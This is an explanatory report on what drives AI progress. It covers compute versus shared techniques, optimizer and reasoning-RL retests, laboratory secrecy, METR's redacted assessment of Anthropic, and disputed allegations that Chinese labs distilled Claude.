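Dividing a term by 0.79 gives the equivalent difference in compute, in powers of ten. For shared progress, 10^(0.69 / 0.79) is about 7.5, so a developer in 2023 needed about 7.5 times as much compute as a similar developer in late 2024 to reach the same score. By the same conversion, DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and the most efficient companies used it about 61 times as efficiently. Among models from a single developer, those at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th.

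These factors are large, but compute grew far more. GPT-4.5, the best model of the last period, used about 5,000 times the compute of Llama 2 70B, the best of the first. That is 3.7 tenfold increases, and 3.7 × 0.79 is about 2.9. The table shows the full calculation for these two models and for the smallest models from major developers that scored at least 15%.

| Change in log-odds from | Best models: Llama 2 70B (30.2%) to GPT-4.5 (84.6%) | Small models: Flan UL2 (16.6%) to Minitron 4B (18.0%) |
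|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total, after rounding | +2.5 | +0.1 |

If only shared progress had changed, Llama 2's score would have risen from 30% to about 46%. Changing only compute would have raised it to about 89%, which is higher than GPT-4.5's actual score because GPT-4.5 was inefficient for an OpenAI model. Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute explains 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier.

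Technique contributes much more to the capability of small models. Minitron 4B did slightly better than Flan UL2 with about a fiftieth of the compute, and shared progress and the developers' own methods contributed about equally to the saving. Part of the saving may not be real, because the formula leaves out the compute used to train a teacher model. A model distilled from a larger one therefore seems to need very little compute.

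Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation in scores, peculiarities of individual models explain 47%, and shared progress explains less than 10%. Shared progress explains so little partly because a technique that everyone adopts raises everyone's score, so it can be very valuable and still explain little of the difference between models.

### How firm the estimates are

The factor of 7.5 depends heavily on which models are included in the regression. The same conversion gives a factor of only about 2.2 for the 122 models from major developers, where the effect is not statistically significant, and about 51 for the larger half of those models. Mertens and colleagues also tested a set of hard mathematics problems, where the factor was 11. It seems safe to say only that shared progress was equivalent to a several-fold increase in compute.

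The timing is also odd. In the full sample, the middle period, from late 2023 to mid-2024, is already 0.70 above the first, so the regression shows no further shared progress after that, though techniques probably kept improving. The period term also includes the effects of anything else that changed over time, such as better training text, test questions leaking into that text, or a different mix of developers releasing models.

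Closed companies rarely publish how much compute they use, so Mertens and colleagues relied on a website's estimates for 16 models. When they left out these models, compute was still the main source of progress at the frontier. They excluded ten reasoning models, including o1, because they had no data on the compute those models use while answering. When they added them, progress at the frontier depended less on training compute. Since the data end in March 2025, just as reasoning models were spreading, the 80 to 90% figure may be too high for the leading models of 2026.

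Some of the gain attributed to compute in this kind of regression also depends on shared techniques. A developer can use 5,000 times as much compute only if it can divide the work among thousands of processors, and much of the software for doing so is public. Without that software, the gain might have been much smaller.

### Why large developers gain more from the same paper

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found that the most valuable techniques don't benefit everyone by the same factor. Mertens and colleagues treat shared progress as a multiplier that is the same for everyone.

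The researchers began with an earlier estimate that better techniques had made pre-training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find the sources of this gain, they removed improvements from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach a fixed level of accuracy. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped, so although multiplying the separate results predicted a 21.7-fold gain over an older kind of model, the improvements together gave only a 7.9-fold gain. Even with generous allowances for untested techniques, the total gain for small models stayed below 100-fold.

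The researchers found much of the missing efficiency when they trained models of different sizes. They compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older architecture that reads text one token at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a low level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extending the trend to 2023 levels of compute gave a factor of 352 for the switch to an early transformer.

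As a made-up example, suppose a model's avoidable error falls in proportion to C^−0.08 with an old method and C^−0.10 with a new one, where C is compute, and both do equally well at 10¹⁶ operations. With 10¹⁸ operations, the new method matches what the old one would achieve with 10^18.5, or about 3 times as much compute. With 10²² operations, the old method would need 10^23.5 to match it, or about 32 times as much. The same technique therefore gives the developer with more compute a multiplier ten times as large.

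The other technique with this property was a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text, which gave a 3.7-fold gain at 2023 levels of compute. On a logarithmic scale, this rule and the transformer together account for 88% of the 3,360-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. They estimate that for someone training with only 10¹⁶ operations, a decade of better techniques brought about a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain from better hardware.

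The study's weak point is its extrapolation, because the factor of 352 depends on a trend continuing far beyond the largest transformer the researchers trained, which had 29 million parameters. The two techniques still supplied most of the gain when the researchers made the difference between the LSTM's and the transformer's trends 25% larger or smaller. The study also stops in 2023, before reinforcement learning for reasoning became widespread.

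If the transformer's advantage grows with scale, the effects of compute and technique can't be fully separated. The transformer was standard by 2022, so its growing advantage would appear in the regression on 809 models as an effect of compute. Compute may explain most of the rise in scores only because everyone already had a published technique that made extra compute worthwhile.

### Whether shared progress closes the gap

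A follower with a fixed budget still benefits from every published technique. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that whether it can catch up that way depends partly on how one measures the gap.

Suppose new techniques triple everyone's effective compute each year, while the leader also uses four times as much raw compute as the year before. Both rates are close to historical estimates. If both developers start with a score of 50% and each tenfold step still adds 0.79 to the log-odds, the scores develop like this:

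| Years | Follower's score | Leader's score | Gap in points | Follower's errors for each error by the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 68% | 85% | 17 | 2 |
| 5 | 87% | 99% | 12 | 9 |
| 10 | 97.7% | 99.98% | 2 | About 110 |

The gap in points grows at first and then almost disappears because no score can exceed 100%, but the leader keeps pulling away when performance is measured by error rate. Fogelson and colleagues prove that the two eventually converge on any measure with an upper limit. If the measure has no upper limit and grows fairly smoothly, they converge only if it grows more slowly than log(log C).

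Both views can be right for different users. The follower's model will eventually be good enough for someone who wants it to complete a fixed, short programming task, but someone who wants to hand over ever longer tasks will keep preferring the leader's. METR's time horizon has no upper limit, and indexes such as the ECI tend to rise with the logarithm of compute. On such measures, shared techniques alone won't close the gap while the leader's compute grows faster.

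### Inventing a technique is cheap, at least at first

Groups with little compute can still contribute techniques. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 pre-training techniques used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and added up the compute for the experiments in each original paper. The transformer experiments took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly a hundred-thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for training the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1. Barnett found that half of the techniques could still have been developed if every group had been limited either to eight H100 processors or to the amount of computation OpenAI used to train GPT-2.

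Nine of the 36 needed almost no computation in total, mostly because they perform the same calculation more efficiently and so don't require a full training run to check. Some of these still needed many processors at once. The experiments for ZeRO, a method of spreading training over many processors, used hardware about as powerful as 50 H100s.

Among techniques that took a significant amount of compute to develop, that amount grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If the trend continues, developing a typical one in 2028 will take about 10²⁴ operations, which few universities could afford.

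Barnett's figures are also lower bounds on the compute researchers used. They leave out failed experiments, work inside closed laboratories, and most of the later tests on large models. For Muon, such a count would include Jordan's experiments but not Moonshot's much larger ones. A group needs those larger tests to know whether a technique will help its own large model. Gundlach and colleagues add that a technique might make small models worse and large ones better, in which case experiments on small models would lead researchers to reject it.

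### Is Muon really twice as fast?

The opposite mistake is adopting a technique that does less than its inventors believed, and it is easier to study. Moonshot reported in February 2025 that Muon needed about half as much compute as AdamW. That September, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) made a much stricter comparison of AdamW and ten rivals. It tested them on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, using one to eight times the standard amount of text, which is about 20 tokens per parameter.

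They suspected that earlier researchers had tuned their own optimizers carefully and AdamW badly. So for each optimizer they changed one setting at a time, kept whatever worked best, and repeated this until no change helped. For the largest models, where this would have taken too much computing, they extended the trends from smaller ones. They were right. In a widely copied recipe for small models, correcting only the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) made AdamW twice as fast. Many optimizers that supposedly doubled the speed of training had been compared with this weak version.

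No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW. Muon was about 1.3 times as fast for the smallest models and only 1.1 times as fast for the largest. Comparisons made partway through training were unreliable because the optimizers' ranking could change before the end.

Three months later, *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen et al., 2025) challenged the finding that the advantage shrinks. The paper derives rules for adjusting Muon's settings as a model grows. With these rules, Muon stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW for models from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, but its advantage quickly vanished when the wrong rules were used.

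They attribute the disagreement to small tuning errors that look like large differences in speed. A model's loss, which measures its prediction errors, falls very slowly as compute (C) grows, roughly in proportion to C^−0.05. A 2% difference in loss therefore corresponds to a difference in compute of about 0.02 / 0.05, or 40%. Slightly poor settings can hide Muon's whole advantage or make it seem to have one when it doesn't.

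Later studies found that Muon's advantage over AdamW depends on the conditions. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Nvidia's researchers trained models with up to 72 billion parameters and found that Muon beat AdamW, especially when the model processed a very large batch of text before each adjustment. On the 72-billion-parameter model, Muon averaged 63.5% in programming against AdamW's 59.0%, but 80.8% in mathematics against AdamW's 84.0%. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) found that Muon won every comparison on small models when both optimizers had equal data. When they had equal time, AdamW won on language, because the standard version of Muon spent more than half of the training time on its own calculations. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports a similar tradeoff for models of the type used for images, with up to 15 billion parameters. Muon eventually reached a lower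 loss, but AdamW reached the intermediate levels in less time.

A faster start may also lead to worse results later. For *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (November 2026), Li, Gai and colleagues pre-trained nearly 600 small models and ran 29,000 rounds of fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples. They measured how much each model learned and how much it forgot. Muon did better than AdamW after pre-training on little text, but worse after pre-training on a lot. When they fine-tuned on mathematics, AdamW overtook Muon at 320 pre-training tokens per parameter for models with 30 million parameters, but at only 10 for models with 600 million. Developers usually pre-train large models on far more than 10 tokens per parameter.

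This would be a disadvantage of Muon if it held for large models, but there is evidence that it doesn't. In *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026), models with 1.2 billion parameters were pre-trained on eight times the standard amount of text and then fine-tuned. They scored 33.8% on school mathematics when both stages used Muon, compared with 27.8% when both used AdamW. The two results may be compatible, because that study measured correct answers on the new task, while Li and colleagues also measured what the model forgot.

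Developers adopted Muon without waiting for the question to be settled. Moonshot had used it for Kimi K2 two months before Wen and colleagues published their retest, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 as later adopters. This was probably reasonable, because a company can test Muon on its own models, and even a 10% saving is worth having on a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars. But two years after Muon's contest record, its advantage over AdamW was still in dispute.

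### Retesting the reasoning recipes

After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, other groups published many variations on its training method. By April, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues had retested a number of the resulting models in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025). They used the same software and rented hardware for every model, gave each its best settings, and repeated the smaller tests ten times.

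The repetitions were necessary because a popular test, AIME 2024, has only 30 questions, so one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 percentage points. A model's answers also depend partly on chance, and a single model's score typically varied by 5 to 15 points between runs. Running the same model on a different computer cluster could change the score by up to 8 points. Many of the original papers had reported gains no larger than this.

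The most disappointing results came from applying more reinforcement learning to a small model that DeepSeek had already distilled from R1. The starting model scored 28.7% on AIME 2024. Open-RS3, whose developers had reported strong gains, scored 29.7%. With ten runs each, the uncertainty of that difference is about 2 points, so the 1-point gain could easily be chance. DeepScaleR was the only variation on this model with clear gains across the tests. It scored 37.0% on AIME 2024, a gain of 8.3 points with an uncertainty of about 2.6, and it also did better on the newer AIME 2025.

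Reinforcement learning raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a pre-trained model from Alibaba, from 64.3% to as much as 79.4% on MATH-500, a test of 500 mathematics questions. Alibaba's own post-trained version scored 82.9%. The most reliable way for a small group to benefit from R1 was distillation, which means training a model on reasoning generated by R1. OpenThinker, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way, scored 30.5% on AIME 2024 and 26.0% on AIME 2025, compared with 12.3% and 7.3% for an ordinary post-trained model of the same size.

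Even a well-tested training method may need changing for a different model. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) describes training a model with 0.8 billion parameters to answer questions with a search tool. The usual reward, copied from work on larger models, gives credit only for an exactly correct answer. It did worst of the three rewards tested, even when the score counted only exact answers. A likely reason, though the paper does not establish it, is that a weak model often gets every attempt at a question wrong, which gives GRPO, the training algorithm, no training signal.

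### Gains from random rewards

In a June 2025 retest, *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and replaced the correct rewards with worse and worse ones. In one version, they rewarded only particular wrong answers. In another, each answer had a 50% chance of a reward, regardless of its content. The random rewards raised the model's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards.

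Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the model must already have had the ability. Shao and colleagues traced part of the gain to the model more often writing its solutions as computer code, which it did not run. Before training, it did this in 65% of its answers and got 60.9% of those right, compared with 28.0% of the others. After training, it used code in more than 90% of its answers. If each kind of answer stayed equally accurate, a rise from 65% to 90% would lift the total score from 49.4% to 57.6%, which accounts for about 8 of the 21 points gained.

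In the paper's February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues explain how noise can strengthen a model's habits. They attribute the effect to GRPO's cap on each change in probability. A 20% cap never limits increases for a word that already has a 90% chance, because no chance can exceed 100%, but it does hold back a word with a 2% chance. Over many steps, this favours whatever the model already tends to do.

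When Shao and colleagues tried the same false rewards on Llama and OLMo, two model families from other developers, they usually saw no gain, and some models got worse. Two recently published methods, training a model on a single example and rewarding it for agreeing with its own most common answer, also worked well on Qwen models but often failed on the others. This was a problem for the field because Qwen had become the standard model for such research. Shao and colleagues cite ten papers whose conclusions were based mainly on experiments with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Researchers had chosen it because it was free to download and good at mathematics, but relying on it meant they could mistake a peculiarity of one model family for a general technique.

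Their own result soon needed correcting as well. They had measured the model at 49.4% before training, but Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured it at 64.3% with a standard setup. Counting from the higher figure removes about 15 points from every gain:

| What earned a reward | Reported gain in points | Gain from a starting score of 64.3% |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| The model's most common answer | 27.1 | 12.2 |
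| The correct answer, with one training example | 26.0 | 11.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 | 9.2 |
| Chance | 21.4 | 6.5 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 | −1.1 |

This correction is rough because nobody retested the trained models in the standard setup, where they might also have scored higher. Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards* gives a similar estimate of about 5 points for random rewards and 15 for correct ones. Much of the original gain probably came from the model learning to present its answers in the format the test required, which a better prompt could have achieved without training.

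Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including this one, and found that most reported starting scores well below the official or standardized ones. In several cases, the trained model did worse than the original model did when tested properly. Posts on X about these papers had each received between 50,000 and more than 500,000 views. The random-rewards result had also spread before the paper was on the usual preprint site. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, by one of the paper's co-authors, reported a gain of 15.8 points from random rewards, and the preprint later reported 21.4.

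Researchers still disagree about what Qwen had learned before this training. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) explains the results by data contamination, meaning that Qwen's training text had included test questions and their answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports this by tracing how false rewards activate memorized answers inside the model. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that random rewards mainly change how varied the model's answers are, based on experiments with data that its authors believe was not in Qwen's training text. These explanations could all be partly true.

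The version of *Spurious Rewards* presented at a conference in 2026 recommends testing every new method on several model families, with random rewards as a control. This is easy because the models and the training code are public. Public release let dozens of groups build on the same unusual model, and it also let others repeat the experiments on Llama and OLMo within months. Outsiders could not have run this check on a closed model, because they can't retrain it.

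## What laboratories keep secret, and copying a model through its answers

Researchers could recheck the reasoning recipes of 2025 because both the methods and the Qwen models were public. The leading American laboratories once published their methods too. OpenAI's 2020 GPT-3 paper gave the model's size, architecture, learning rate and mix of training text. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* of March 2023 described the model's test results at length but left out its size, architecture, hardware, and training compute, text and method. OpenAI cited competition and the safety implications of such large models.

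Google DeepMind became more guarded too. Google researchers had published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported, from interviews with current and former staff, that DeepMind researchers now needed more approvals to publish, and that "strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months. Rivals can eventually read a delayed paper, unlike the missing parts of the GPT-4 report, but six months may be long enough for DeepMind to train another model with the technique before other groups learn of it.

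As of 2026, Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot still publish many of their methods. American companies publish long documents about a new model's tests and safeguards, but much less about how they made the model. Outsiders seldom learn what a company has left out. They got a partial view in November 2026, when the evaluator METR reported on 11 weeks of research inside Anthropic.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

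In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR examined whether Anthropic's progress had sped up and how much of any acceleration was due to AI. Its staff saw test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and efficiency gains, and internal surveys, and interviewed about 15 key Anthropic employees.

In return for this access, Anthropic could redact the report. According to passages quoted on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog thezvi, METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the confidential details could speed up other AI developers, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". In the same statement,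 reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

METR estimates that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. The main evidence left in the public version is Anthropic's own variant of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

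The factor of two covers everything that changed at Anthropic, including its use of AI. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI, and Infobae reports that METR estimates the share at about 80%, again with a lot of uncertainty. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

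Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that, in informal polls, those using the strongest internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because faster individuals don't make the whole company faster by the same factor. Suppose half the time needed for an improvement goes on staff work and half on waiting for experiments. If the staff work becomes 12 times as fast, the total time falls from 1 to 0.5 + 0.5/12, or about 0.54, so the company improves its models only about 1.8 times as fast. The even split is invented, but the example shows how both figures could be roughly right.

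METR's estimate could be too high, because the index consists of tasks that are easy to check and because progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. METR's researchers disagreed on some points, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. METR accepts no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free use of their models. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they cannot see.

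METR's figure of 1.9 is higher than the 1.7 that Anthropic had published earlier with its Haiku 5.5 model, because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate.

### How private research tools could widen the gap

A laboratory that builds a better research assistant can use it for months before anyone else does. The table shows where a follower would stand relative to the leader after a year if it started four months behind and kept its old pace while the leader sped up by one of METR's factors.

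| Leader's new pace | How long ago the leader was at the follower's level | Time the follower needs to reach the leader's present level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 4 months | 4 months |
| 1.3 | About 6 months | About 8 months |
| 2 | 8 months | 16 months |
| 3 | About 9 months | 28 months |

For example, if the leader starts four months ahead and works at double speed for a year, it adds 24 months of old-pace progress while the follower adds 12. The follower is then 16 months of its own work behind. Yet the usual backward-looking measure gives a gap of only eight months, because the leader, working at double speed, passed the follower's current level eight months earlier.

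In the table, only the leader has useful AI tools, which is too pessimistic for the follower. Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude to develop software for training models and to advance its research on architectures. The leader's advantage from AI tools depends on how much better its private tools are than the ones on sale. The policy researcher Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says AI companies also run their models with far more compute than outsiders can afford, so they get more research out of the same model.

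Public scores don't yet show a clear widening of this kind. In December 2026, Raschka still put the best open-weight model only about three months behind. But scores for released models can't show how far ahead unreleased ones are, and METR has published such an assessment for only one company.

### Why ideas are harder to guard than weights

A company that wants to keep its lead has to protect both its models and its methods. The weights of a large model take up perhaps a terabyte or more, and a company can keep them on a few well-guarded servers. But the central idea of a method can be short enough to state in one sentence. GRPO's, for example, is to compare several answers to the same question instead of training a second network to judge them.

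Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, warned in Situational Awareness (2024) that such ideas were almost unprotected. He wrote that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, that employees discussed them at parties in San Francisco, and that some were readable through office windows. He thought laboratories could protect the secrets, because perhaps only dozens of people needed the details of any one breakthrough. His example was trading firms that keep their methods secret even though an employee could reveal them in an hour's conversation.

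*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organization RAND, identified 44 ways an outsider could obtain a laboratory's methods. The experts consulted for the study rated human sources as a highly feasible route even for attackers with few resources. An employee can unintentionally give something away in a conference talk or a casual conversation, and better computer security can't prevent that.

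The RAND researchers describe five levels of protection. The first two are ordinary good practice, and the third adds measures such as programmes to detect disloyal employees. At the top two levels, people work in isolated rooms shielded against electronic eavesdropping, undergo government-style vetting, and face limits on travel and communication. The central principle is compartmentalization, in which each person learns only what their own job requires. The researchers don't recommend a level, because the right level depends on the secret and on who might want it.

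They also cite an estimate that better techniques halved the compute needed for a given result about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A lead of t months in techniques is therefore equivalent to having 2^(t/8) times as much compute, or about 1.4 times as much for four months and 2.8 times for a year. Aschenbrenner expected well-kept secrets to be equivalent to having 10 to 100 times as much compute. At the estimated rate, a factor of 10 requires a lead of about 27 months, and a factor of 100 requires more than four years.

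American laboratories have not had leads that long. Aschenbrenner named reinforcement learning as one of the breakthroughs that the United States could still keep from China, and in January 2025 DeepSeek published a working recipe for it. His argument was about what would happen if laboratories kept their secrets well, and he thought they were keeping them badly, so DeepSeek's publication doesn't refute it. But DeepSeek had already published GRPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm in its recipe, in 2024, before OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1. At least that part of the recipe therefore did not depend on a leak from o1, and better security at OpenAI could not have stopped DeepSeek from developing it.

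### What secrecy costs

Strict secrecy probably slows the laboratory that adopts it, as hiding entries seems to have slowed progress in the MathWorks contests. Researchers can't improve on another team's work if they don't know what that team has tried. The RAND researchers expect security to conflict with productivity more for ideas than for weights, because ideas appear in so many conversations and documents.

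Aschenbrenner answers that a 10% slowdown may hurt a single company, but that a country is better off making 90% of the progress and keeping it than making all of it and having it stolen at once. His argument is weakened by the fact that a leaked idea usually doesn't give a rival an equal model immediately, because the rival still needs compute, data and months of engineering. The realistic tradeoff is somewhat slower progress for a longer lead. Whether that is better depends on how many months secrecy adds to the lead, which nobody has measured.

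Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. If a closed laboratory tests a new optimizer against a badly tuned rival, or makes a mistaken claim about safety or speed, only its own staff can notice. McCandlish observed that outsiders find it hard to judge the rate of progress because most of the research happens inside the leading companies.

METR's arrangement with Anthropic is a compromise in which a few outsiders see the evidence and the public gets their conclusions. This is much better than relying on the company's word, but it doesn't let a second group repeat the analysis. Mowshowitz proposes that Congress demand the full report, which would give officials the evidence without giving it directly to rivals.

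### How distillation works

A company can guard its methods well and still sell answers from the finished model to anyone with an account. Those answers are useful training material. In distillation, a developer uses them to teach a "student" model to respond as the "teacher" does:

1. The developer collects prompts that call for the skill it wants, such as thousands of programming problems.
2. The teacher model answers them, ideally with its intermediate steps.
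3. The developer discards poor answers. For programming problems, it can run each solution and keep only those that work.
4. The developer trains the student to predict the teacher's answers token by token, much as a model learns from ordinary text in pre-training.

Training reduces a penalty for each token, usually −ln q, where q is the probability the student gave to the teacher's choice. If q is 0.1, the penalty is 2.3, and if training raises q to 0.5, it falls to 0.7. Suppose that at some point in an answer the teacher chooses one word 70% of the time and another 30% of the time. Over many examples, the student's average penalty is lowest when it gives the two words those same probabilities. The student can learn them from the written answers alone, but it needs more examples than it would if it could see the teacher's internal probabilities.

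Distillation can save a lot of work because the teacher's developer has already done the search that produced good answers. In reinforcement learning, a model may try a hard problem many times before it finds a solution that passes, but a student can start from the solution. OpenThinker gained a great deal from R1's reasoning in this way.

A teacher model's answers contain almost nothing about how its developer made it. A correct repair to a program can teach a student model to repair similar programs, but it doesn't show which optimizer the developer used, how the developer arranged the attention calculation, what rewards it chose, or which experiments failed. A group that trains a student on these answers can therefore acquire an ability without learning the technique behind it. To go beyond the teacher's level, the group needs its own techniques or a newer teacher.

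Besides supplying answers to imitate, a teacher can write new problems or grade the student's attempts, with the grades serving as rewards in reinforcement learning. A student trained on these grades learns from its own attempts and is less closely tied to what the teacher would have written. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude for this kind of grading.

### What Anthropic alleges

Distillation is legal and common when a company uses its own models or has permission. The Bulgarian news site Dir.bg reports that Elon Musk has said his company distilled OpenAI's models while developing Grok. The dispute is about developers who copy a rival's model against the rival's terms, often through accounts under false names.

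In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. None of the three had replied publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributed further campaigns to seven laboratories in China.

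| Anthropic's statement | Company accused | Period | Exchanges alleged |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | MiniMax | Not given | Over 13 million |
| February 2026 | Moonshot | Not given | Over 3.4 million |
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | Not given | Over 150,000 |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| September 2026 | Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
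| September 2026 | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |

The two figures for Alibaba overlap in time, so they can't be added. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters about the September allegations, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Ces employés de ByteDance utilisent des IA américaines, ils sont virés illico* reports that Alibaba, to dispel suspicions about its Qwen models, had already stopped its employees from using Claude.

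For comparison, DeepSeek used about 800,000 samples in one of the main post-training stages of R1. Most of the alleged totals are many times larger, so they would be big enough to matter if the accused companies trained on the exchanges. The exception is the February figure for DeepSeek, which is less than a fifth of 800,000.

The number of exchanges may differ from the number of training examples. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek sent some of their own customers' requests to Claude, passed off the answers as their own models' work, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. Part of the total may therefore reflect answering customers more than distillation. Anthropic also says that laboratories buy saved conversations from resellers, so the number of training examples could be higher than its records suggest.

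Anthropic says it attributed the campaigns with high confidence, using network addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other companies. Outsiders can't examine most of this evidence. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the matter, and it uses the campaigns to argue for limits on chip exports to China that it already supported. It claims that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on American models, but its figures don't establish this, because counting exchanges measures the scale of the copying and not how much better the copies became.

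Anthropic released a new Claude model while MiniMax was allegedly collecting answers, and within 24 hours MiniMax had redirected nearly half of its requests to the new model. Distillation may therefore start within a day of a model's release, although the copying company still has to train and test its own model.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Six days later, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, wrote that the US government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3. According to The Straits Times' *White House accuses China's Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI*, he also accused Moonshot of building an internal platform for large-scale distillation and switching between ways of accessing American models to avoid detection. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that US authorities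 were finding "watermarks" of American models in Chinese ones. Neither man published evidence.

Moonshot had rejected the suspicion the day before Kratsios's statement. *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026) reports that Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's business with corporate customers, said K3's improvement came from original changes to the architecture and that the model was not a distilled copy of an existing one. Antena 3's *CNN*, a Romanian version of a CNN article, also reports that Moonshot denied the accusations. The Chinese government had earlier called similar complaints baseless.

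The timing counts against the strongest version of the charge. Braden Hancock of the Laude Institute, a research organization, pointed out that Fable had been publicly available only since 1 July. He did not think anyone could collect enough data, train such a strong model and release it in two weeks. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, added that imitation matters less as leading models depend more on reinforcement learning, which takes a lot of compute. Moonshot could still have used Fable's answers late in K3's post-training, or answers from older Claude models throughout.

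Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research, analysed answers from Moonshot's Kimi K3 and found that the model called itself Claude in a significant share of them, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. This suggests that K3's training text contained a lot of Claude's writing, but it doesn't show which Claude model wrote the text, whether Moonshot collected it deliberately, or how much it improved K3.

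In its September account of Moonshot's conduct, Anthropic mainly discusses its own Opus models. It mentions one distillation case involving its Fable or Mythos class of models, but most of the published detail supports a charge of copying Claude in general, which is broader than what Kratsios alleged. Moonshot's denial is fairly narrow, because a company can design its own architecture, train a large model from scratch and still use a rival's answers in post-training. K3 would then not be a copy of Claude, but Moonshot would have saved some work by copying Claude's answers.

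### Whether a copier can overtake

People often argue that a model trained to imitate another can catch up with it but never overtake it. The mathematics supports this for the simplest form of distillation. The student's penalty is lowest when it answers exactly as the teacher does, including the teacher's mistakes, so better imitation can only bring the student up to the teacher's level.

A student model can outperform its teacher if the developer selects among the teacher's answers. Suppose the teacher solves a type of problem on 40% of its attempts. If it tries each problem eight times, the chance of at least one correct solution is 1 − 0.6⁸, or about 98%. A developer that can check the solutions may train the student only on correct ones, and the student might then succeed on more than 40% of its first attempts. The student can improve further through its own reinforcement learning, or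 by learning from several teachers with different strengths. These methods work best in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers, and much less well for open-ended work.

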